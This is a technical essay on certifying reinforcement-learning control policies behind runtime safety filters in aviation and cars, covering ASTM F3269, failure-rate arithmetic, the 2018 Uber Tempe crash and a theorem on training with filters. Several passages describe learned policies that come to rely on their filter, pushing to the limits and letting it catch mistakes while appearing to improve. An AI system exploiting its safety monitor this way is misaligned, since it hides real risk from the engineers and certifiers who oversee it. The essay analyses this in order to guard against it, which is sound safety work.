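The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far only proposed rules. In November 2025 it published detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it describes as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*,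 adds that a second proposal in 2026 would add the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. In a summary of its work for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal.

In June 2026 EASA released a third issue of its concept paper on AI, which extends the agency's technical guidance to reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. The paper supports future rules but is still only a proposal, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

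In the United States, the FAA's roadmap scheduled two draft policy documents on machine learning for the end of 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject. Research has moved to higher assurance levels, and in July 2026 the agency's technical centre published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), which concerns a level A function. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published a month earlier, assessed runtime assurance among other methods and still called for new standards and certification processes. For now, the FAA works out criteria with each applicant in project-specific papers.

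These committees have therefore not finished a standard for certifying, on its own, a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The draft closest to publication would exclude such a policy at level A, both because it was trained by reinforcement learning and because of its level of criticality.

### How much flying would be enough

If nobody can vouch for how a policy works inside, its designers might hope to fly it until the record is convincing. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why this fails at level A. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of flying T hours without one is then e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than λ, the test must be so long that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

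e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ

For λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, T is about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years to accumulate those hours. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the policy to correct the fault would produce a new policy with no test hours.

Ten thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete three billion flight hours in less than two weeks, but every hour would depend on the same model of the aircraft and its surroundings. If the model omits a kind of gust that causes a crash once in ten million real flight hours, the simulations will record no crashes even though the real rate is a hundred times the limit.

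The argument is much weaker when the permitted failure rate is higher. Showing that a policy meets a limit of 10⁻³ failures per hour takes 3,000 failure-free hours, which ten drones could fly in 13 days. At 10⁻⁵ it takes 300,000 hours, which is expensive but possible for a large fleet. So an engineer may be able to justify using a policy without a filter on a small drone over empty land by testing alone, provided the test flights resemble the real ones.

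### Flying inside a trusted bound

The standards organisation ASTM offers a way to fly software that its designers cannot certify directly. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, applies the Simplex idea to certification. This edition replaced one from 2017, and ASTM still listed it as active in March 2026. The standard is mainly for drones but may also apply to aircraft with crews.

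In F3269, a *complex function* is anything not developed by accepted aviation methods, such as a neural network, a part from a car or, in the appendix's ground-collision example, the pilot. A complex function may control the aircraft as long as trusted components keep the aircraft within fixed limits. These components form the filter and consist of an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more fallback controllers, called recovery functions.

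The designer sets two boundaries. The outer one marks the acceptable limits, and the filter has failed if the system crosses it. The inner one is the trigger threshold, at which the monitor switches control to the fallback. The gap between them has to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The car approaching a wall at 12 m/s takes 18 m to brake. If the distance reading is 0.1 seconds old, the computation takes 0.05 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage, the car covers another 4.2 m first. The threshold therefore has to be at least 22.2 m from the wall.

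The designer must also work out where the filter can protect the aircraft at all. If D_M is the set of conditions in which some monitor reliably detects trouble, and D_R the set in which some fallback can deal with it, the filter covers only the conditions in both:

D_covered = D_M ∩ D_R

D_R corresponds to the recovery region in Simplex. The aircraft may rely on the filter only within D_covered, so if the monitor works at night but the fallback needs daylight, the filter does not cover night flights. The mandatory requirements for each component are as follows.

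| Component | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Clean all untrusted data, check all data for consistency, and report its accuracy, age and update rate |
| Safety monitor | Watch continuously, detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state, and choose one source of commands at a time |
| Switch | Take instructions only from the monitor, and pass on commands from exactly one source at all times |
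| Fallback controller | Use only trusted data, be ready at the moment of selection, and keep the output within the outer boundary |

The monitor must also be able to switch control from the complex function to a fallback, from one fallback to another, and back to the complex function. If there are several fallbacks, it needs a rule for choosing among them, and if several monitors disagree, an arbitrator must make the final choice. The system as a whole must prevent harmful jolts when control switches, and must detect and handle failures in the filter's own components.

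In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the filter's components need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If an unfiltered policy would need level A, so does the filter around it. The filter therefore has to be simple enough for engineers to develop it to that level, which they could not do for the policy. EASA applies similar reasoning to the AI tools that aviation companies use. A tool needs qualification if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not need it if someone independently verifies all of that output.

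F3269 describes filters with a switch that must pass on either the policy's command or the fallback controller's. A CBF filter fits this description less easily because it slightly corrects the policy's command instead of replacing it. A designer would probably have to present the filter's whole optimisation as a fallback controller and route the policy's command to it through the input manager.

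Some of the guidance that matters most for a learned policy is recommended rather than required. Designers should prevent frequent switching, keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, and avoid using a filter to make up for a badly designed complex function. The mandatory requirements don't limit how often the complex function may need the fallback, so a policy that constantly relies on the fallback could meet them all, as long as the fallback works every time.

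### Two channels

A certifier has to consider the chance that the filter fails. Multiplying the policy's estimated error rate by the filter's estimated failure rate assumes that the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli warned against making this assumption for two versions of the same software. Conditions that are hard for one program are often hard for the other, and showing that they fail together rarely enough would take as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

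Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to justify a multiplication in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. They pair a complex channel, which certainly has faults, with a channel so simple that it may have none. Applied to a policy and its filter, let p be the probability that the policy makes a demand on the filter in a given hour. Let s be the probability that the filter has a flaw. A flawless filter never fails, so harm requires both a demand and a flawed filter:

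probability of harm in an hour ≤ p × s

The multiplication is valid because a flaw is a lasting property of the filter, so whether a given hour brings a demand doesn't affect whether the filter is flawed. Fog may make both the policy and a flawed filter fail in the same minute, but it cannot introduce a flaw into a filter that was built without one. The bound is also cautious, since it counts a flawed filter as failing on every demand.

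In this argument, "flawless" means that the filter would handle every demand in its working life, so its specification has to be right as well as its code. The argument also depends on estimates of p and s, which come from people whose mistakes can be linked. Engineers who misunderstand how the aircraft stalls, for example, may both train the policy badly and specify the filter wrongly. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for shared mistakes that would defeat both channels, which changes the bound to C + (1 − C) × p × s. If C is one in a million, the bound can't fall below 10⁻⁶, however low the estimates of p and s are.

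The value of s must also be believable. Suppose a certifier accepts that a short, formally proved filter has a one in a thousand chance of containing a flaw. To reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the policy may then need the filter at most once per million hours, which is still a strict requirement on the policy.

### Counting demands

Engineers often use a less demanding version of the calculation, which allows the filter to fail occasionally. They multiply the demand rate by q, the fraction of demands on which the filter fails. If a policy makes one demand per 1,000 hours and the filter fails once per million demands, then

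10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

which meets the limit for catastrophic failures. Now put a policy behind the same filter that leans on it and makes 100 times as many demands, or one every ten hours. The result is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is acceptable for a hazardous failure but not for a catastrophic one. The filter hasn't changed, and both policies may have looked equally safe in every test flight. Action aliasing makes the second kind of policy likely when training carries no penalty for interventions.

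The two numbers need very different evidence. If a policy flies 3,000 hours behind its filter without making a demand on it, its designers can be 95% confident that its demand rate is no more than one per 1,000 hours. The filter makes these flights safe, and its log provides the count of demands. The log will usually overstate the rate, because a cautious filter also corrects actions that would have done no harm. One demand can also produce many logged interventions. When the filter brakes the full-throttle car for three seconds at ten control steps a second, it intervenes 30 times in response to one demand.

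Showing by testing that q is at most one in a million would require the filter to handle three million representative demands without a failure. By comparison, the F-16 ground-collision system had 1,670 recoveries in its test campaign. Most of the evidence for such a small q has to come from proof and analysis, with tests to check the assumptions.

The value of q used in the multiplication must also hold for the demands this policy makes. Suppose the filter never fails on ordinary demands but fails on one in a thousand hard ones, such as stopping at high speed on a wet surface. If one demand in a thousand is hard, q is 10⁻⁶, as in the example. If the new policy makes 100 times as many demands and one in ten is hard, q rises to 10⁻⁴ and the rate of harm to 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the original figure. But if all the extra demands are easy, the rate of harm stays at 10⁻⁹ per hour, because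 the number of hard demands per hour hasn't changed. A certifier therefore needs to know how hard the demands are as well as how many there are.

How often the filter intervenes can directly affect its reliability. A car that brakes hard once a month has cold brakes each time, but if the policy leaves every stop to the filter, the brakes may still be hot from the last stop and slow the car less than the filter assumes.

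### Updating the policy, changing the filter, removing it

One advantage of F3269 is that, according to ASTM, the 2021 edition lets designers upgrade the complex function after certification with as little change to the approval as possible. The FAA's roadmap is stricter because it subjects each new version of a learned system to safety assurance. The two are compatible if the assurance for a filtered policy concentrates on what the filter's proof does not cover, including the demand rate.

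| | Policy updated | Filter changed | Filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's proof and coverage | Still valid if the aircraft, sensors and limits are unchanged | Redo at the filter's full assurance level | No longer protects anything |
| Number and kind of demands | Measure again | Measure again, because the policy may reach new states | Every demand may now cause harm |
| The policy itself | Check that it still does its job | Check that it still does its job under different corrections | Assure it to the level the filter had to meet |

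When the policy is updated, the engineers can keep the most expensive part of the safety case, but they can't reuse the old demand rate, because the new version might complete its missions faster by having learned to fly closer to the limits and let the filter catch its mistakes. Performance figures alone would make that look like an improvement. Repeating the 3,000 hours of filtered flying would take 100 drones 30 hours each, which is practical for a fleet but would slow down a company that retrains every week.

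A policy that keeps learning in flight is harder to assess, because there is no fixed version to measure. The FAA treats such systems as a research topic and expects them to remain one for more than three years after its 2024 roadmap. Phan and colleagues' rover would be one of these systems if it used its newly trained weights during a mission. Its filter would still keep it safe under the same assumptions, but nobody could say in advance how high the filter's demand rate would be.

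Changing the filter means redoing nearly all of the certification work. Even after a small code edit that moves one threshold, engineers must recompute the coverage, the delays and the false-alarm rate at the highest level that the aircraft function requires.

If the filter is removed, the demand rate becomes an estimate of the accident rate. A policy with one demand per 1,000 hours looked excellent with its filter, but without it would exceed the 10⁻⁹ limit by a factor of a million. The policy that relied on the filter would be expected to have an accident about every ten hours. To justify removal at level A, the designers would need either billions of hours of testing or a proof about the policy itself. Some methods of training a policy to run without its filter have proved bounds, but these depend on assumptions about the machine and how well the training worked.

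### Objections to relying on a filter

The FAA is not yet convinced that runtime assurance is enough. In its roadmap, it asks how a designer knows that the model used to judge the aircraft's behaviour is right, how confident anyone can be in the backup, and why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safety. The last question is easy to answer for the F-16, because an automatic climb keeps the jet from hitting the ground but can't fly its mission. A designer whose fallback can do most of the job will find it harder to justify a learned policy.

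Shared sensors are a more serious problem because they can make the policy and the filter fail together. If both use the same altimeter and it reads 300 m too high, the policy will descend too far and the filter will allow it. If such a fault occurs once in ten million hours, it adds 10⁻⁷ per hour to the risk, a hundred times the calculated 10⁻⁹. The consistency checks in F3269 help only if they can compare the altimeter with an independent source, such as a radar or a satellite position. Giving the filter its own sensors is better protection, though it adds weight and cost.

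Filters that share a wrong model, such as one that assumes dry-road braking on a wet road, all make the same error, even if each filter is built perfectly. A wider safety margin helps, but it makes the filter intervene more often, and each intervention has its own risks.

A filter's interventions can carry large risks. In a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones, which Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the filter ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. This is sensible over empty fields but would be dangerous over a town. Suppose a filter triggers unnecessarily once in 10,000 hours, and one in a thousand of these interventions causes a crash. Unneeded interventions would then cause 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, even if the filter never missed a real emergency. Littlewood and Rushby extended their analysis to unneeded interventions for this reason. A policy that relies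 on its filter increases the risk because it triggers the fallback more often.

Shared data and a hazardous intervention combined in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air appeared too steep. Boeing added it to adjust the aircraft's handling, so it was not a safety filter in the full sense, but it did override the pilots' control. On each flight it relied on one sensor. False readings set it off repeatedly on both flights, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. F3269 addresses this kind of failure by requiring consistent data and a recovery that stays within limits.

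An alternative is to verify the policy directly. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked properties of 45 small networks that gave drones collision-avoidance advice. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons that output zero or their input, whichever is larger. For any given pattern of which neurons output zero, the network is a linear formula that a computer can check exactly. There are 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many to try one by one, so the program rules out large groups together and splits a case only when it has to.

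To help decide whether to keep a filter, designers can check whether the safe set S contains any state x for which the policy π leads outside S, that is, f(x, π(x)) ∉ S. If the computer proves that there is none, a switching filter would never intervene. The inductive argument for Simplex then applies to the policy alone, and the designers could remove the filter without losing the guarantee. They would have to repeat the proof after every update, but the aircraft would need no extra computing power in flight.

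Verifying a policy works best when it has a few inputs with a clear physical meaning. When the input is a camera image, it is hard even to specify which images correspond to safe states. Katz and colleagues verified properties of the networks' advice, which is a smaller task than proving that an aircraft following the advice stays safe. A verified policy also depends on the same model and sensors that a filter would, and it has no second channel to catch a mistake in the proof.

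## The 2018 Uber crash: a car's emergency braking switched off

In aviation, engineers who remove a filter have to redo the safety case, but companies testing self-driving cars in Arizona in 2018 did not have to. Uber ran its test cars there with the factory-fitted emergency braking switched off. On the evening of 18 March, one of those cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe.

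The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had equipped with its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The NTSB also found that Uber had increased the risk by disabling the Volvo's emergency braking system without fully replacing it, and by designing its own software to hold back hard braking in an emergency.

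### The Volvo's own system, and why it was off

The factory system, called City Safety, uses radar and a camera to detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals ahead. If a collision is likely, it warns the driver, and if the driver does nothing, it brakes. It can avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian at speeds of up to 43 mph, and can reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. City Safety is therefore a limited safety filter around a human driver. It acts late and may only lessen an impact, so it doesn't guarantee safety as an invariant safe set does.

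Volvo had made it possible for City Safety to switch off automatically when Uber's software took control. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible, for two reasons. Uber's radars worked on the same frequencies as the Volvo's, so the systems were likely to misread each other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if City Safety and Uber's software both sent braking commands. In aircraft, the switch that F3269 requires prevents this kind of conflict between commands.

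Early news reports gave a different explanation. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) quoted Uber as saying it had disabled the Volvo's braking to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and Fortune (2018) reported the same. This sounds like a concern about false alarms, although two controllers competing for the brakes could also make a car behave erratically. The final report mentions false alarms only as the reason for a delay in Uber's own software.

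### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and calculated another path, and the operator could take over, though she received no alert. If the permitted braking could then prevent the collision, the software used it. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

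Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because the software might detect hazards that did not exist and make the car brake or swerve violently. This was a reasonable concern, since needless hard braking at 45 mph increases the risk of being hit from behind. Over the previous 18 months, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though these figures don't show whether false alarms caused any of them. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development.

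The delay was dangerous in combination with the braking limits. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a deceleration of v²/(2d), which rises as the car gets closer. At 20 m/s (45 mph), with a stationary obstacle 28 m ahead, the car needs 7.1 m/s², just over Uber's limit. One second later the obstacle is 8 m away and the car needs 25 m/s², far more than its tyres can deliver. So unless the obstacle moved or the software had misjudged it, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, and the software then did not brake hard at all. The F-16 system avoids needless climbs by waiting until the last moment at which a recovery still works, whereas Uber's delay began when the permitted braking was already too weak.

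### The last six seconds

The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across it from the left, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at just under 45 mph. The car's data gave the NTSB this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects her; classified as a vehicle outside the car's path |
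| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, predicted to stay still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, predicted to stay still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, predicted to stay still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
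| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle in the car's path; steering around it no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | Delay ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | 39 | Impact |

The car slowed slightly before the delay ended because the software had already planned a right turn. The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

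The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. She was walking towards the car's lane throughout, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object.

When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and needed to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. Tempe police determined that it could brake at an average of 9.0 m/s² on that road. At full braking, it could still have stopped, but with less than a tenth of a second to spare. Brakes take time to respond, and if these had taken 0.3 seconds and then worked fully, the car would have hit her at about 20 mph instead of 39.

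Uber's limits ruled out even that. The software could increase braking by at most 5 m/s³, up to a maximum of 7 m/s², which took 1.4 seconds to reach. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 m to stop from 44 mph. It was that far from the point of impact a little over two seconds before the crash, when the software still predicted that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

### What City Safety would have done

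Volvo simulated the approach with City Safety switched on, using the car's recorded position and speed. It ran 20 simulations, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle based on the videos. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car hit her at less than 10 mph in three runs and avoided her in the other 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

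These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors were ideal and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Slowing from about 44 mph to less than 10 is also a larger reduction than 28 mph, the most that City Safety can slow a car for a pedestrian, according to the NTSB.

The NTSB concluded that City Safety, Volvo's emergency braking system, might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Outside tests support this conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same car model at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of the system avoided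 a crossing adult at up to 37 mph.

In Volvo's simulation, City Safety began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Much of the difference in outcome therefore came from what Uber's software did after recognising it.

### A human as the replacement

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the operator as Uber's primary countermeasure in emergencies. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

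The operator had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, after a new tablet made it easier to log events.

The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and get worse at it when the automation seldom fails. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the software driving. The decline in monitoring complicates any estimate of risk based on how often the filter is needed. Better driving software makes the filter necessary less often, but if the filter is a person, that person also misses a larger fraction of the cases that need intervention.

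The crash shows what can happen when engineers disable or delay emergency braking so that the rest of a system runs smoothly. The crash is not evidence about whether a policy becomes dependent on its filter. City Safety was off whenever Uber's software drove, so the software was not trained with it and could not have learned to rely on it.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash. When it resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, it kept City Safety's warnings and braking on. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority in which circumstances. Within nine months of the crash, the companies had engineered fixes for both problems that had originally led to City Safety being switched off.

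Uber also shortened the one-second delay in stages and then removed it. The software now braked hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. Braking could build up at 20 m/s³, so it could reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. The software also kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

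Uber reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. A car can stop from that speed in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software can wait longer before deciding. The report doesn't show whether false alarms would have stayed as rare at the old speed.

Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking early enough to avoid her. The car did not need City Safety in this simulation, but Uber still kept it on.

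### Checkers beside learned drivers

Some newer cars leave much more of the driving to an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into a driving plan. NVIDIA, the chip maker, supplies one such system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The system runs conventional safety software in parallel with the network, and a human must also supervise it because it is a driver-assistance product. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows the car following either the network's plan, once validated, or a fallback plan, much as in Simplex. In June 2026, NVIDIA described the checks on AI models in its wider safety platform as deterministic and rule-based, and said they include automatic emergency braking. Having one supplier for the network and the emergency braking should make it easier to settle which of them controls the brakes.

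According to the NVIDIA brief, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's vehicle operating system to the highest level of the car industry's functional safety standard, and TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronics. The CLA also earned five stars from Euro NCAP, partly for its collision avoidance. These results are reassuring about the platform and the emergency braking, but they don't measure how reliably the checker rejects a bad plan from the network.

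Waymo, which runs taxis with no one in the driver's seat, also puts a separate checker on board. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, and the checker verifies the paths the software proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the checker tests every path against physical limits and traffic laws. But Waymo describes the checker as AI-based and says it also uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Because the checker is not purely rule-based, the Simplex argument that a filter can be trusted because it is simple only partly applies.

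Waymo's driver isn't purely end-to-end either. Besides the network's internal signals, it produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads that the checker can test a path against. However, the part of the model that generates the paths also generates signals for checking them. In Tempe, a checker that relied on Uber's classifications would have approved the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. City Safety had its own radar and camera, so it could have caught the error.

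Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios points out that this argument also suits Waymo commercially, because its rivals Tesla and Wayve are building such systems. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but that figure doesn't isolate the checker's contribution from the rest of the system. Waymo doesn't say in either post whether the checker is active while the driver trains in simulation, so it is unclear whether the driver could have learned to rely on it.

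## Training and deploying with the same filter: a theorem and a robot game

A policy that has learned to rely on its filter can still do its job well as long as the filter stays on. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that if the filter is perfect and stays in place after training, the best policy behind it performs as well as the best policy that never causes a failure. Engineers have often suspected that filtering lowers performance, because a filter that keeps overruling a policy seems bound to limit what the policy can learn.

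### Two versions of the same problem

The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process. It combines the states, actions, probabilities p(x′ | x, u) and reward r(x, u) with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Oh and colleagues add a set of failure states and look for the policy with the highest expected return among those that never reach one:

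maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ)], subject to P(no xₜ is ever a failure state) = 1

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker condition, which limits failures only on average. A car that crashes once in 10,000 runs might meet that condition but would violate the stricter one used here.

To meet the condition, a policy has to stay inside the largest invariant safe set, so the safe actions in a state are those that are certain to keep the machine there. A perfect filter then has two properties:

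F(x, u) is a safe action for every proposal u

F(x, u) = u whenever u is already safe

The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so full braking is as acceptable as the nearest safe action. For the car approaching a wall, the switching filter is perfect if its braking figure is right, but the barrier filter with α = 1 is not, because it brakes a car that could safely keep accelerating.

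In the second version of the problem, the filter is part of the machine, so the next state and the reward both depend on F(x, u). The theorem about this filtered problem has three parts. First, training in it never causes a failure, whatever action the policy proposes. Second, the filtered problem is an ordinary decision process, so any algorithm that converges on those also converges here. Third, if a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered problem, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe return on the real machine.

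### Why the filter costs nothing at the optimum

Suppose a machine has one working state and three speeds. Running slowly earns a reward of 1 per step and running at medium speed earns 2, and both are safe. Running fast earns 30 but wrecks the machine, which then earns nothing more. With γ = 0.9, the best safe policy always runs at medium speed, for a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

With a filter that replaces "fast" with "slow", the three proposals earn 1, 2 and 1 per step, so the best policy still proposes medium speed and gets 20. The filter removes the option of earning 30, which no safe policy could have used.

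The general proof works the same way. The best achievable value V of a state satisfies the Bellman equation, in which V is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

V(x) = max over safe u of { r(x, u) + γ E[V(x′)] }

In the filtered problem, the maximum is over all proposals, and the reward and next state depend on F(x, u). The first property of a perfect filter ensures that it outputs only safe actions, and the second ensures that it can output every safe action. Both maxima are therefore over the same set of executed actions. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best values are equal.

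The claim about ε follows because a policy's proposals lead to the same executed actions in the filtered problem as on the real machine with its filter. A policy that proposes medium speed 95% of the time and fast otherwise earns 1.95 per step on average. Its return is 19.5 in both training and operation, 0.5 below the best.

If the filter replaces "fast" with "medium", a policy that always proposes "fast" also gets the best possible return of 20, just as the full-throttle car performed as well as the car that braked by itself. The theorem therefore doesn't show that removing a filter is safe.

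### Assumptions that fail in practice

Apart from some technical conditions on the sets involved, the theorem rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Does it hold in practice? |
|---|---|
| Every training run starts in the largest safe set | Usually achievable, though not if a fault or a shove can start the run badly |
| Rewards are bounded | Yes, for most tasks |
| The machine and the reward do not change over time | Often fails, as brakes wear and roads get wet |
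| The filter is perfect and does not change | Fails for most complex machines |
| The algorithm converges and explores enough | Uncertain for neural networks |

Engineers can use the filter to check the starting states. In their drone experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues drew random starting states until the filter could find a safe plan from one.

A perfect filter is much harder to obtain. Computing the largest safe set on a grid becomes impractical above about six state variables, according to Oh and colleagues, and a walking robot has dozens. Engineers therefore use filters that are too strict, too loose, or both in different places. If the filter on the three-speed machine also blocks medium speed, the best return drops to 10, and training cannot raise it. If the filter allows fast speed, training will favour wrecking the machine, because the return is 30 instead of 20.

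The theorem identifies the best policy but assumes that training converges to it. Convergence proofs mostly cover simple settings, such as an algorithm that keeps a table of values for a small number of states and actions. With neural networks, action aliasing can stop a policy from improving before it reaches the optimum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given training run will find the best policy.

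### The case against projecting actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) showed how a filter can reduce performance when it works by projection, which means executing the safe action nearest to the one proposed. The nearest safe action is not necessarily the best one.

Suppose an action consists of an acceleration u₁ and a steering command u₂, and its long-run cost is

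(u₁ − 2)² + (u₂ − u₁ + 2)²

The action (acceleration, steering) with the lowest penalty is (2, 0), which has a penalty of 0. If the filter allows accelerations only up to 1, it replaces this action with the nearest safe one, (1, 0), which has a penalty of 2. The best safe action is (1, −1), with a penalty of 1, because a car that accelerates less should also steer differently. The filter reduces the acceleration but leaves the steering at the value that suited the original acceleration.

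Gros and colleagues found this problem in Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and then picks the best. In a safe system, the estimates can be accurate only for safe actions, because the machine never executes the others. The algorithm may still pick an unsafe action because of a poor estimate, and projection then moves it to the wrong safe action. The researchers fix this by searching for the best action among only the safe ones, which gives (1, −1) directly.

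The theorem resolves this objection for a policy that trains with its filter and learns the value of its proposals from their outcomes. Such a policy learns that proposing (2, 0) has a cost of 2, while proposing (2, −1) has a cost of only 1 because the filter changes it to (1, −1). It can therefore learn to steer correctly, even if it never learns to limit its own acceleration. The objection still applies in full to a policy trained without the filter.

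Gros and colleagues also showed that projection can bias the updates in algorithms that adjust a policy directly. To avoid this bias, if the policy always gives the same action in the same state, the update has to leave out the directions that the filter blocks. If the policy chooses at random, the update should combine the probability of the original proposal with the value of the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues later proved that some common algorithms already do this. When the critic estimates the value of states only, training with the filter in the environment produces exactly the same updates as training with it inside the policy. Choosing and implementing the algorithm correctly therefore avoids the bias, which doesn't contradict the theorem. Gros and colleagues did not investigate how much return a biased algorithm loses in practice.

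### Tests on a simulated car and drone

Oh and colleagues tested their recipe on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated safety problems, using a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it must drive fast along a circle without touching the wall. The car receives 72 measurements in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many to compute an exact safe set. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback controller, trained a network to estimate whether a state is safe, and built two filters from the controller and the network.

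The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action only if the car stops without hitting anything. A stopped car stays safe, so this filter doesn't depend on the network being right.

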